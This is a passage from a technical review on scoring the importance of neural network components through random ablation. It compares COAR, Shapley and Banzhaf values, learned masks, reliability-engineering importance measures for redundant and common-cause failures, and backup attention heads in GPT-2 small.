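With switches, an ordinary linear regression recovers the first-order terms of the decomposition. Let least squares choose the intercept $b$ and the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(Z) - b - \textstyle\sum_i w_iZ_i\big)^2\Big].$$

Since the switches are independent, the regression can find each weight without regard to the others:

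$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, Z_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_i)} = \mathbb{E}[F \mid Z_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid Z_i = 0].$$

The first-order Hoeffding term is $w_i(Z_i - q)$, and its variance is $q(1-q)w_i^2$. The weight $w_i$ is thus a signed version of the first-order Sobol index.

It is also an average of marginal contributions, like a Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ be the margin when only the components in $S$ are on. Then

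$$w_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} q^{|S|}(1-q)^{d-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

At $q = 1/2$ every set has the same weight, and $w_i$ is the Banzhaf value, a measure that game theorists devised for the power of a voter. Averaging $w_i$ over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value instead, because

$$\int_0^1 q^{|S|}(1-q)^{d-1-|S|}\,dq = \frac{|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!}{d!},$$

which is the fraction of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. As $q$ approaches 1, $w_i$ approaches the effect of ablating component $i$ alone.

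All of these values agree if the components don't interact, but otherwise they can change a lot with the share of components that the experimenter ablates. The table gives the weight of one component for a margin that equals 1 when the stated components are on and 0 otherwise.

| Components needed | 5% ablated | 50% ablated | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All of twenty | 0.38 | 0.000002 | 0.05 |
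| Either of two | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When half the components are off, a behaviour that needs twenty of them almost never occurs, so the regression finds almost no effect. The Banzhaf and Shapley values also do not distinguish the first case from the third, where one component can back up the other.

A low ablation rate also makes the function look more additive. When two components are both needed, their interaction accounts for $(1-q)/(1+q)$ of the variance, where $q$ is the probability that each component stays on. This share is a third when each component is switched off half the time, but under 3% when each is switched off one time in twenty.

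### COAR

Shah and colleagues fitted this kind of regression in 2024 and called the method COAR, for component attribution via regression. For each example, they ablated thousands of random subsets of components by setting their weights to zero, recorded the margin, and regressed it on the switches. They then tested whether the fitted coefficients predicted the results of new random ablations.

| Network and data | Components | Share ablated | Ablations in the fit | Correlation on new ablations |
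|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

These correlations give a lower bound on the sum of the first-order Sobol indices, which the paper does not state. That sum equals the square of the best possible linear correlation, and a fitted regression can't do better. The first-order terms therefore account for at least about 72% of the variance in the GPT-2 experiment and 42% in the ResNet-50 one. The rest is a mixture of interactions and estimation error, which can't be separated using the correlation alone.

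The ablation rate also has an effect in practice. The GPT-2 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the effects of ablating 1% of the components and 0.83 with the effects of ablating 5%. For ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues fitted one set of scores with 5% ablated and another with 10%. The first set was better at predicting the effects of small ablations, and the second was better for large ones. A COAR score is therefore specific to an ablation rate, and anyone who reports one should give the rate.

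Shah and colleagues ablate a fixed number of components in each run instead of deciding independently whether to switch off each one. Since the number left on never changes, adding the same constant to every score and adjusting the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine the differences between scores but not their common level. This ambiguity affects neither the ranking nor the correlations in the table.

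On ResNet-50, the best alternative to COAR was to ablate each component alone and add up the effects. This gave a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR. The gap is unsurprising because the test ablates 1,136 components at once. Two methods based on integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the real input, had low correlations on all three image classifiers. COAR's scores were also useful for editing ResNet-50. Ablating eight components chosen using these scores cut the model's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact.

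### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) had earlier used the Shapley value itself to score the filters ("neurons") of an image classifier. The value of a set of neurons is the network's accuracy when every neuron outside the set is fixed at its mean output. Ghorbani and Zou estimated each neuron's Shapley value by removing neurons in random orders and averaging the drops in accuracy when that neuron was removed.

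Two shortcuts made this feasible for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. The first was to treat all further drops in that order as zero once accuracy fell below a threshold. The second was to stop sampling a filter once its confidence interval showed clearly whether it belonged in the top 100. On a smaller network, the second shortcut cut samples from around 100,000 per filter to fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and the resulting values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the slower estimates.

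Removing the ten highest-ranked filters cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The result was striking in 2020, but the test is weak by current standards because it compares the ranking with random selection and measures only how much accuracy falls.

The first shortcut cut computation almost tenfold, which suggests that the network stopped working after losing roughly a tenth of its filters. Shapley's rule gives sets of every size the same total weight, but here most sizes contribute nothing, so these values probably describe a network with most of its filters on, much as COAR's do.

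### Why these are not Shapley effects

Ghorbani and Zou's values divide accuracy among the components, whereas Shapley effects divide variance. If $F = 3Z_1 - Z_2$, the ablation game gives the components values of 3 and −1, while the Shapley effects of the two switches are 0.9 and 0.1. Only the ablation values show that the second component lowers the output.

The axioms also fit the ablation game better. Additivity is hard to justify for variances, but it is natural here because a neuron's value for accuracy on two sets of images is the sum of its values for each. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that cannot share patient data but could each compute a neuron's contribution and then add up the results. A component that later layers ignore is a null player and gets zero, so "Shapley's joke" doesn't arise.

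### Smaller games and other averages

Scoring two or three components exactly takes little computation. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) define a three-player game inside each attention head, where the players are the head's queries, keys and values. The head compares queries with keys to compute its attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values. Each player can carry activations from the clean prompt or from a corrupted one, which makes eight combinations per head. The worth of a combination is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

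The resulting Shapley values weight the connections from earlier components into each channel. In the John-and-Mary task, queries received most of the credit in the heads that write the name into the answer, while keys received most of it in the heads that steer those name-writing heads away from the repeated name. The values have no sampling error because there are only eight cases to run, but the game measures the head's output, not the network's.

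*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes the minimum of an input's marginal contributions, instead of their average as in the Shapley value, to find inputs that no combination of the others can replace. In the paper's example, a signal passes from $X_1$ to $X_2$ to $X_3$ and then to the output, gaining noise at each step. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, while the minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so the method selects only $X_3$.

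The method relies on null monotonicity, the condition that if adding a component to some set changes nothing, adding it to any larger set also changes nothing. Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying the method to attention heads and MLPs with on/off gates, but caution that redundancy or nonlinear interactions could violate the condition. Their experiments cover only the selection of statistical features.

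The problem looks serious for transformers. If the output is $Z_1Z_2$, switching on the first component does nothing while the second is off, so the first component's minimum contribution is zero even though the behaviour depends on it. The same applies to any early component that acts only through a later one. Ablation contributions can also be negative, in which case the minimum no longer identifies redundant components as it is meant to in the theory.

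*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores heads without ablating them. For each of 500 mathematics problems, the study records which tokens a head attends to most, then computes the entropy of these records, a measure of how varied they are. A head's score is its entropy plus half of its mutual information with each of the other heads in the layer. This is meant to be a Shapley value that ignores groups of three or more heads.

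Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. When up to about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less.

The entropies appear to measure the size of the dataset. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the value that results when each head's record is different on every one of 500 problems. Any two heads then share all their information, whatever they do. The same collapse affects activations that identify the prompt. Bouchaffra interprets the uniform values as redundancy between heads and the negative terms for groups of three as higher-order redundancy, but this collapse would produce both.

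The score also gives shared information the wrong sign. If the value of a set of heads is its joint entropy, the interaction between two heads is minus their mutual information, so the Shapley value would subtract the shared information that this score adds. The pruning result may simply reflect that heads with unvarying attention patterns are safer to remove.

### Do these scores predict better than gradients or learned masks?

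The strongest recent results come from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trains a score for every component. Each training step draws a random budget $k$ and converts the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. Higher scores get higher mask values. Each component's activation becomes a mixture of its own value and the donor's, in proportion to its mask. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the network keeps its original answer. Because the budget varies, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size, each nested in the next.

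This method resembles the Shapley value. Drawing the budget uniformly corresponds to Shapley's equal weighting of set sizes. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent from equal scores gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. If the output were built only from sums and products of different switches, integrating the gradient while raising all the switches together would give exactly the Shapley values. Further training moves the scores away from this first-step result and towards favouring the components that work best together.

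Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has twelve combinations of task and model, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked fraction of components, replaces the rest with donor activations, and measures how much of the original margin remains as the fraction grows from 0.1% to 100%. On the official leaderboard, which scores connections between components, the method averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In their own comparison, it also beat one-at-a-time patching, several gradient methods and two other kinds of learned mask. The differences were statistically significant for both components and connections.

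The size of the lead needs careful interpretation, because a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the kept circuits produce a far larger margin than the full network does, which they can do by leaving out components that normally reduce the margin. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and also note that the score depends mostly on large circuits, so even a random ranking earns about 0.25. They therefore added an accuracy-based measure that gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, their standard method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component.

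In their rankings, the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned masks mostly on MLPs and hardly at all on attention heads. One-at-a-time patching agreed with the learned masks. The disagreement on MLPs fits the GPT-2 small results of Guo and colleagues, in which the standard scores and the swap index disagreed about the first MLP.

The results of a second comparison are less clear. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces the answer backwards through a simplified version of the network in a single pass. The paper tested rankings of heads and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, by zeroing the top components and by keeping only those components. On factual prompts, the method's combined score was 123.5, against 81.4 for attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching. On the John-and-Mary task, it scored 86.9 against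 84.4, but ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. This benchmark may not measure causal importance well, since such a crude ranking beat both methods.

Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads. The correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was close to arbitrary. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905.

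Neither comparison includes COAR or Neuron Shapley, so neither shows whether random switches beat learned masks. The two kinds of test also favour different scores. Let

$$F = 4Z_1Z_2Z_3 + 1.1Z_4,$$

with half the components off on average. The regression weights are 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, and no other additive scores predict random ablations better. But someone who keeps the three highest-ranked components will keep the fourth and only two of the first three, for an output of 1.1, when keeping the first three would have given 4. A learned mask can find that trio because it trains on the sets it will have to keep. COAR's advantage over gradients, in turn, comes from a test that draws its ablations in the same way as the data that COAR was fitted to.

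## How does reliability engineering score parts that back each other up?

A neural network whose components are switched off at random is like a machine whose parts fail at random, and engineers have ranked the parts of such machines for more than half a century. These machines have many backup parts. A nuclear plant, for example, has several emergency diesel generators and several pumps for the same job, so a single failure rarely causes an accident. A useful score must therefore show how much a part matters when another part can replace it.

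### Fault trees and four measures

Risk analysts start from the event they want to prevent, such as damage to a reactor's core, and work backwards to its possible causes. They draw these as a fault tree, in which AND and OR gates connect the "top event" to basic events such as "pump A fails to start". A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if it contains no smaller cut set. If either of two pumps can cool the core but both need the same valve, the minimal cut sets are {valve} and {pump A, pump B}.

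Let $p_i$ be the probability that part $i$ fails and $Q$ the probability of the top event. Write $Q(1_i)$ for the value of $Q$ when part $i$ is certain to fail and $Q(0_i)$ for its value when the part is certain to work. If the parts fail independently,

$$Q = p_i\,Q(1_i) + (1-p_i)\,Q(0_i).$$

Four common measures use these quantities:

| Measure | Formula | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance, $B_i$ | $Q(1_i) - Q(0_i)$ | Where would a change in reliability matter most? |
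| Fussell–Vesely importance | $\dfrac{Q - Q(0_i)}{Q}$ | Which parts should we improve or inspect more often? |
| Risk achievement worth | $\dfrac{Q(1_i)}{Q}$ | Which parts must stay in service? |
| Differential importance | $\dfrac{B_i\,dp_i}{\sum_j B_j\,dp_j}$ | Which parts account for the effect of a proposed change? |

Birnbaum importance is the derivative of the system's failure probability $Q$ with respect to part $i$'s failure probability $p_i$. It is also the probability that the other parts are in a state where the system fails if and only if part $i$ fails. When a behaviour either survives or fails, a component's weight in a regression on random ablations is its Birnbaum importance at the chosen ablation rate.

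Rearranging the formulas gives $p_iB_i/Q$ for Fussell–Vesely importance and $1 + (1-p_i)B_i/Q$ for risk achievement worth. Within one system, a part's Birnbaum importance and failure probability therefore determine both of the other scores. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) compares two ways to rank parts, one using Birnbaum importance and failure probability and the other using Fussell–Vesely importance and risk achievement worth.

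*A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making* (Borgonovo and Apostolakis, 2001) introduced the differential measure for changes that affect several parts at once. In its formula, $dp_j$ is the small change in part $j$'s failure probability that a proposed change would cause. The differential measure is additive, unlike the other three measures, so a group's score is the sum of its members' scores.

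### Two pumps

Suppose a system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails independently with probability 0.01. The system fails with probability $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Each pump has these scores:

- Its Birnbaum importance is 0.01, because it decides the outcome only when the other pump has failed.
- Its Fussell–Vesely importance is 1, because the system would never fail if this pump never did.
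- Its risk achievement worth is $0.01/0.0001 = 100$, because taking it out of service makes system failure 100 times as likely.
- Its differential importance is 1/2 when both failure probabilities change by the same amount.

The low Birnbaum score and the high risk achievement worth are both correct. Losing one pump adds only about 0.01 to the probability of failure, but that is a large increase over 0.0001. Disabling one pump while the other was working would have no visible effect.

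### A shared cause

Now let a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance error repeated on each pump. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to model it is the beta-factor model, which splits a part's failure probability into a fraction $\beta$ from the shared cause and a fraction $1-\beta$ from the part's own causes. Here $\beta = 0.1$, so the shared cause has probability 0.001 and each pump fails on its own with probability 0.009. The system now fails with probability

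$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108.$$

This is nearly eleven times the earlier figure, although each pump is as reliable as before. The shared cause accounts for about 92.5% of the new figure. In the table, the differential measure assumes that every probability changes by the same percentage.

| Scored item | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
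| Each pump, no shared cause | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Each pump's own failures | 0.009 | 0.075 | 9.2 | 0.07 |
| The shared cause | 1.0 | 0.925 | 925 | 0.86 |

To see this, an analyst must list the shared cause as a separate item. If the list contains only the two pumps, each still has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 1, since a pump that never failed for any reason would prevent every system failure. The analyst might then recommend a third pump, which would make system failure 100 times less likely if there were no shared cause, but only 7% less likely if there were a cause that disables all three.

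The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a realistic example in its incident analysis handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). A plant has three diesel generators and needs only one. Each has a probability of about 0.027 of failing while running, and only about 1.4% of failure events affect more than one generator. Even so, common causes contribute 0.000105 to the probability of losing all three, while independent failures contribute 0.000018.

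If one generator has already failed, the common-cause probability rises to 0.0039, partly because only two generators remain and partly because whatever disabled the first may affect them too. Under the NRC handbook's rules, this increase stands even if the other two are tested and found to work. A shared failure is unlikely even after the first failure, so the other two would usually pass the test anyway.

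Seeing a part fail is therefore different from removing it. In the two-pump system, if pump A is switched off for maintenance, the system fails with probability 0.01, because pump B is as reliable as before. But if pump A fails in service, the probability that pump B has failed too is $0.00108/0.01$, or about 0.11. Marginal and conditional replacement of an activation differ in the same way.

Spares of different designs can also share a cause of failure. In 1998, the packing that seals the pump shafts failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC handbook nevertheless limits common-cause groups mostly to redundant parts within one system, because data on wider links are scarce, and treats the omission of those links as a source of uncertainty. When analysts know which part is shared, such as one power supply feeding several valves, and are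 studying its failure, the handbook calls for adding it to the fault tree explicitly.

### When no single part looks important

Scoring parts individually can also miss the importance of a group. *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry, 1998) concluded that a group's importance has no simple relation to the scores of its parts, and that some common measures therefore don't reflect sensitivity realistically. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the same concern in a letter to the commission, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), and called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary".

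The letter gives one set of thresholds then in use. A part counted as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2. It also counted if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeded 0.1 or its risk achievement worth exceeded 100. Consider three redundant pumps, each with a failure probability of 0.01, that share a valve with a failure probability of 0.0001. Each pump has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.0099 and a risk achievement worth of 1.98. The second value is below 2, so no pump counts as highly significant. If all three pumps fail, the probability of system failure rises 9,900-fold, to 1.

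Suppose the plant then relaxes maintenance on all parts below the threshold, and each pump becomes five times as likely to fail. The probability of system failure would rise by 4% if this happened to only one pump, but it rises by 123% when it happens to all three. The differential measure is additive but doesn't solve this problem. Because it relies on derivatives, it adds up the effects of small changes correctly but would predict a rise of only 12% here.

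The decision in this example resembles factor fixing, and plant operators face it in practice. An NRC rule lets them exempt parts of low safety significance from certain special requirements. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, its 2018 guidance on risk-informed decisions, the NRC prefers that operators recalculate the plant's risk after the proposed change. When they can't, it accepts importance measures as one input, but warns that rankings apply to single items and don't directly measure changes in risk.

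The guide also asks operators to show that the combined effect of all their changes is acceptable. It rejects using the same thresholds for every plant, because a given percentage increase matters more where the risk is already high. It notes that no measure of group importance is widely accepted, and it requires tests of whether the ranking holds under different assumptions about common causes. A part generally counts as highly significant unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't.

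According to ACRS, some operators used Top Event Prevention Analysis instead of importance measures. This method finds success paths, which are sets of parts that are enough to prevent the accident, and uses them to choose which parts to protect. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they keep a small circuit and ablate everything else.

### Shapley effects for failures

Fault trees describe parts that either work or fail. When a computer model has continuous inputs, such as loads and temperatures, failure usually means that the output $Y$ exceeds a threshold $t$. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, by Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), adapts Shapley effects to this case by replacing $Y$ with an indicator that equals 1 if $Y > t$ and 0 otherwise. These "target Shapley effects" show which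 inputs determine whether the system fails. A separate method, conditional analysis, examines what drives the output once the system is in the failure region.

Target Shapley effects divide the variance of the failure indicator, $p_t(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of failure. The two independent pumps each have an effect of 1/2. When the shared cause is added as a third input, its effect is 0.925, and each pump's own failures have an effect of 0.037. If the only inputs are the two pumps' observed states, each effect is 1/2 again, and the shared cause gets no credit because even a method that handles correlated inputs can only assign credit to its inputs.

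Estimating target Shapley effects is hard because failures are rare. Monteiro and colleagues give a rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million ordinary model runs. Specialised sampling methods concentrate on the failure region and need far fewer runs to produce a sample of failing inputs. Earlier estimators of the effects either needed too many runs or relied on nearest neighbours, which work poorly with more than about ten inputs.

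The method that Monteiro and colleagues published in June 2026 uses only the failing sample, an estimate of $p_t$ and the known distribution of the inputs. For any set of inputs $u$, it computes the closed index of the failure indicator as

$$S_u^{\text{clos}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g_u(X_u)}{f_u(X_u)}\,\middle|\,\text{failure}\right] - 1\right),$$

where $f_u$ is the ordinary density of those inputs and $g_u$ is their density among failures. If the inputs have the same distribution in failures as in ordinary runs, the ratio is 1 and the index is 0. The formula also works for the pumps, with probabilities in place of densities. A given pump has failed in every system failure but in only 1% of ordinary cases, so the ratio is 100, the same as its risk achievement worth. The index is then $0.0001/0.9999 \times 99$, or about 0.01. Almost all of the variance comes from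 the interaction between the pumps.

To apply the formula, the method fits $g_u$ on one part of the failing sample and averages the ratio over the rest. It repeats this as inputs are added to the set in random orders, then averages the increase from each added input to get its Shapley effect. Repeating the random split shows how much the estimates vary, without new runs of the model. However, the resulting error bound only measures how far an estimate may be from the estimator's own average. If the fitted density is systematically wrong, that average is wrong too, and the bound doesn't show it. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that density estimation can bias the results and that its quality isn't guaranteed in general.

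An interpretability researcher could define failure as a negative logit margin. GPT-2 small fails by this definition on about 9% of the factual prompts Guo and colleagues used, so failures would not be too rare. But the estimator requires the inputs to have a joint density, and activations with exact deterministic relationships between them don't have one.

### Where the comparison with networks holds

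Neural networks have shared causes of failure, much like power plants. If two attention heads can each supply the answer but both read the output of the same early MLP, damage to that MLP can disable both. Neither ablating the heads one at a time nor ranking only the heads would reveal this. The list of scored components should therefore include the early MLP, just as a fault tree includes a shared power supply.

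Backup components also cause the same problem in neural networks as in reliability engineering. When either of two components is enough, ablating one has little effect, so a researcher who prunes every component with a low score may remove both. As in nuclear safety analysis, the researcher can guard against this by testing all the proposed removals together before accepting them.

A pump's failure probability of 0.01 comes from operating records. A trained network's heads don't fail at random, so the experimenter has to choose an ablation rate instead, and the scores depend on that choice, as COAR's do.

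Analysts build a plant's fault tree from its designers' knowledge of what each pump is for and how many pumps the plant needs. Neural networks come with no such specification, so researchers have to discover their functions by experiment, and a component may serve several functions or only partly fail at one. Standard fault trees also assume that an additional failure never helps. Some network components lower the right answer's logit, so ablating one of them can restore a behaviour that another ablation destroyed. Adding a component to a cut set can therefore produce a set that is not a cut set.

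Finally, some attention heads change what they do when another head is removed. Standby pumps also start only when needed, but engineers design the switch that starts them and can include its failure in the fault tree. Researchers have to ablate a head to find out which backup heads respond and by how much.

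## How should interaction and redundancy between components be read?

The simplest redundant pair in a network is two components that carry the same bit. Their values, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are both 1 on half of the prompts and both 0 on the other half. The output $Y$ is 1 if either value is 1. Zeroing one component doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies the bit. Zeroing both makes the output 0 on every prompt.

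The scores from earlier sections disagree about how much each component matters:

| Score | Value for each component |
|---|---|
| Change after zeroing it alone | 0 |
| Total index, ordinary prompts | 0 |
| First-order index, product distribution | 1/3 |
| Shapley effect, product distribution | 1/2 |
| Jansen's formula, redrawing it in normal runs | 1/2 |
| Total index, product distribution | 2/3 |
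| Closed index, ordinary prompts | 1 |

Under the product distribution the two bits are independent, so they differ in half of the runs, although they never differ on a real prompt. The output is 1 in three quarters of the runs and has variance 3/16. If $X_1$ is 1 the output is always 1, and if $X_1$ is 0 the output is 1 half the time. The expected output given $X_1$ therefore has variance 1/16, so $X_1$ has a first-order index of 1/3, as does $X_2$ by symmetry. The remaining third of the variance is interaction. Each bit's total index includes all of the interaction, and its Shapley effect includes half.

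Redrawing $X_1$ in normal runs changes the output only when the shared bit is 0 and the new value is 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Under the product distribution, a redraw also changes the output a quarter of the time. The score is 1/2 in normal runs and 2/3 under the product distribution only because Jansen's formula divides by the output's variance, which is 1/4 in the first case and 3/16 in the second. The normal-run score matches the Shapley effect by coincidence, since with three copies of the bit the Shapley effect would fall to 1/3 and the redraw score would stay at 1/2.

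### The sign of an interaction

Now suppose that $Y$ is 1 only if both components are 1. Every number in the table stays the same except the first. The interaction index is 1/3 in both cases because it is a variance and has no sign. Variance-based scores therefore can't be used to distinguish a pair in which either component is enough from a pair in which both are needed.

Joint ablation can show how two components interact. The table shows how far the output falls from its normal value of 1 on a prompt when each component is ablated separately and when both are ablated together. The last column is the joint fall minus the sum of the two separate falls.

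| Relationship | Zero $X_1$ | Zero $X_2$ | Zero both | Excess damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Some papers interpret the sign the opposite way. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, and *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a transformer that classifies sprays of particles, both call negative excess damage redundancy. In the jet tagger, zeroing two first-layer heads together lowered the margin by 0.73, while zeroing each separately lowered it by a total of 2.24. At least one head therefore did more damage alone than both did together. The damage overlaps, which is presumably why the study calls it redundancy, but the heads cannot be backups for each other in the sense that removing either alone changes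 little. Anyone who prunes "redundant" heads needs to know which convention a paper follows.

The sign of the excess also depends on the replacement value. In the either-is-enough case, replacing $X_1$ with 1 instead of 0 changes the output on every prompt whose bit is 0, and replacing $X_2$ with 1 as well adds no further change. The excess is now −1, so the same pair looks as if both components are needed.

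### Fourteen times the damage

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a case of excess damage. Ye trained four-layer transformers, with 20 components each, to reverse or sort short lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Ye then ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights and, separately, by the drop in accuracy after mean ablation. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting.

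Ye calls a component a Gradient Bloat if the gradient ranks it at least six places too high, and a Hidden Hero if the gradient ranks it at least six places too low. In the sorting models, ablating one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. The paper bases its claim that joint ablation does 14 times the damage expected from the individual results on these figures.

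However, the ratio divides the joint drop by the average single drop, not by the sum of the single drops. The models had about 3.5 Bloats each, counting only attention heads. If Ye ablated all of them, the single drops would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times that. This is still a large excess, but it varied between models. In one of the ten, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, which is less than the sum of the single drops. Bloats are also defined partly by low single damage.

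Part of the excess may come from using accuracy as the measure. Suppose a margin of 1.5 includes a contribution of 1 from each of two components. Removing one leaves 0.5, so the answer is still right, while removing both leaves −0.5, so it is wrong. The effects on the margin are additive, but accuracy falls only when both components are removed. Ye counts a list as correct only if every number is right, which makes this threshold effect likely. Repeating the joint ablations with the logit margin as the measure would show how much of the excess remains.

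*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) argues that damaging redundant elements should have little effect. In the two-copy example, this holds only if one copy is left intact. The study found that perturbing the most synergistic quarter of the heads hurt performance more than perturbing random or redundant heads. Because the redundant heads were perturbed together and performance still fell less, they were probably not one another's only backups.

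Redundancy also affects which circuit a search finds. A method that removes connections one at a time would drop whichever copy of a duplicated bit it tested first and then have to keep the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using groups of prompts that differed in how common their tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one group of prompts also helped on the others. A core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Two circuits with different parts may therefore perform the same computation.

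### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of backup components in a language model comes from the John-and-Mary task. In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* described a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, including three "name movers" that copy the right name into the answer. When the researchers knocked out these three, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", copied the name instead. To knock out a head, they replaced its activations with their average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but not the information about which name is repeated.

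*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Other work found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla, a larger model, and called it the Hydra effect. A 2024 study by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed this "self-repair" partly to layer normalisation and partly to neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

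A single-head patching score can hide interactions of this kind. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two experiments on the same head. One puts the head's corrupted activation into a clean run, and the other puts its clean activation into a corrupted run. The difference between the two effects is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network:

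$$\mathrm{INT} = \left(Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{clean, head corrupted}}\right) - \left(Y_{\text{corrupted, head clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}\right).$$

Restoring the clean activation of one name mover, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), raised the margin by 2.58, but corrupting that activation in a clean run lowered the margin by only 0.29. The interaction is therefore −2.28. The head ranks first in one experiment and 12th in the other.

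The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. The two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly between the runs, and that otherwise its upper bound grows with the distance between the activations.

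A head's negative interaction with the whole network doesn't show which heads can replace it. Four of the documented backups behave like name movers and have negative interactions, but ablating the name movers changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02. The same ablation changed other backups more. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

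Even the excess damage of a specific pair can have more than one explanation. The S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. All 36 pairs between these two groups had negative excess damage, as expected when both are needed. The S-inhibition heads had positive excess damage with two heads that lower the right name's logit, but neither group backs up the other. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halved the harm done by one of these two heads, so removing that head helped less.

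### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong and colleagues turn the search for backups into a two-step experiment called conditional co-ablation. The experimenter chooses a primary set $\mathcal{S}$, such as the three name movers, and ablates each other head twice, once in the intact network and once with $\mathcal{S}$ already removed. If $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $M$, head $u$ gets the score

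$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S} \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. In the two-copy example, each component has no effect in the intact network but a large effect once the other is gone, so its score is high.

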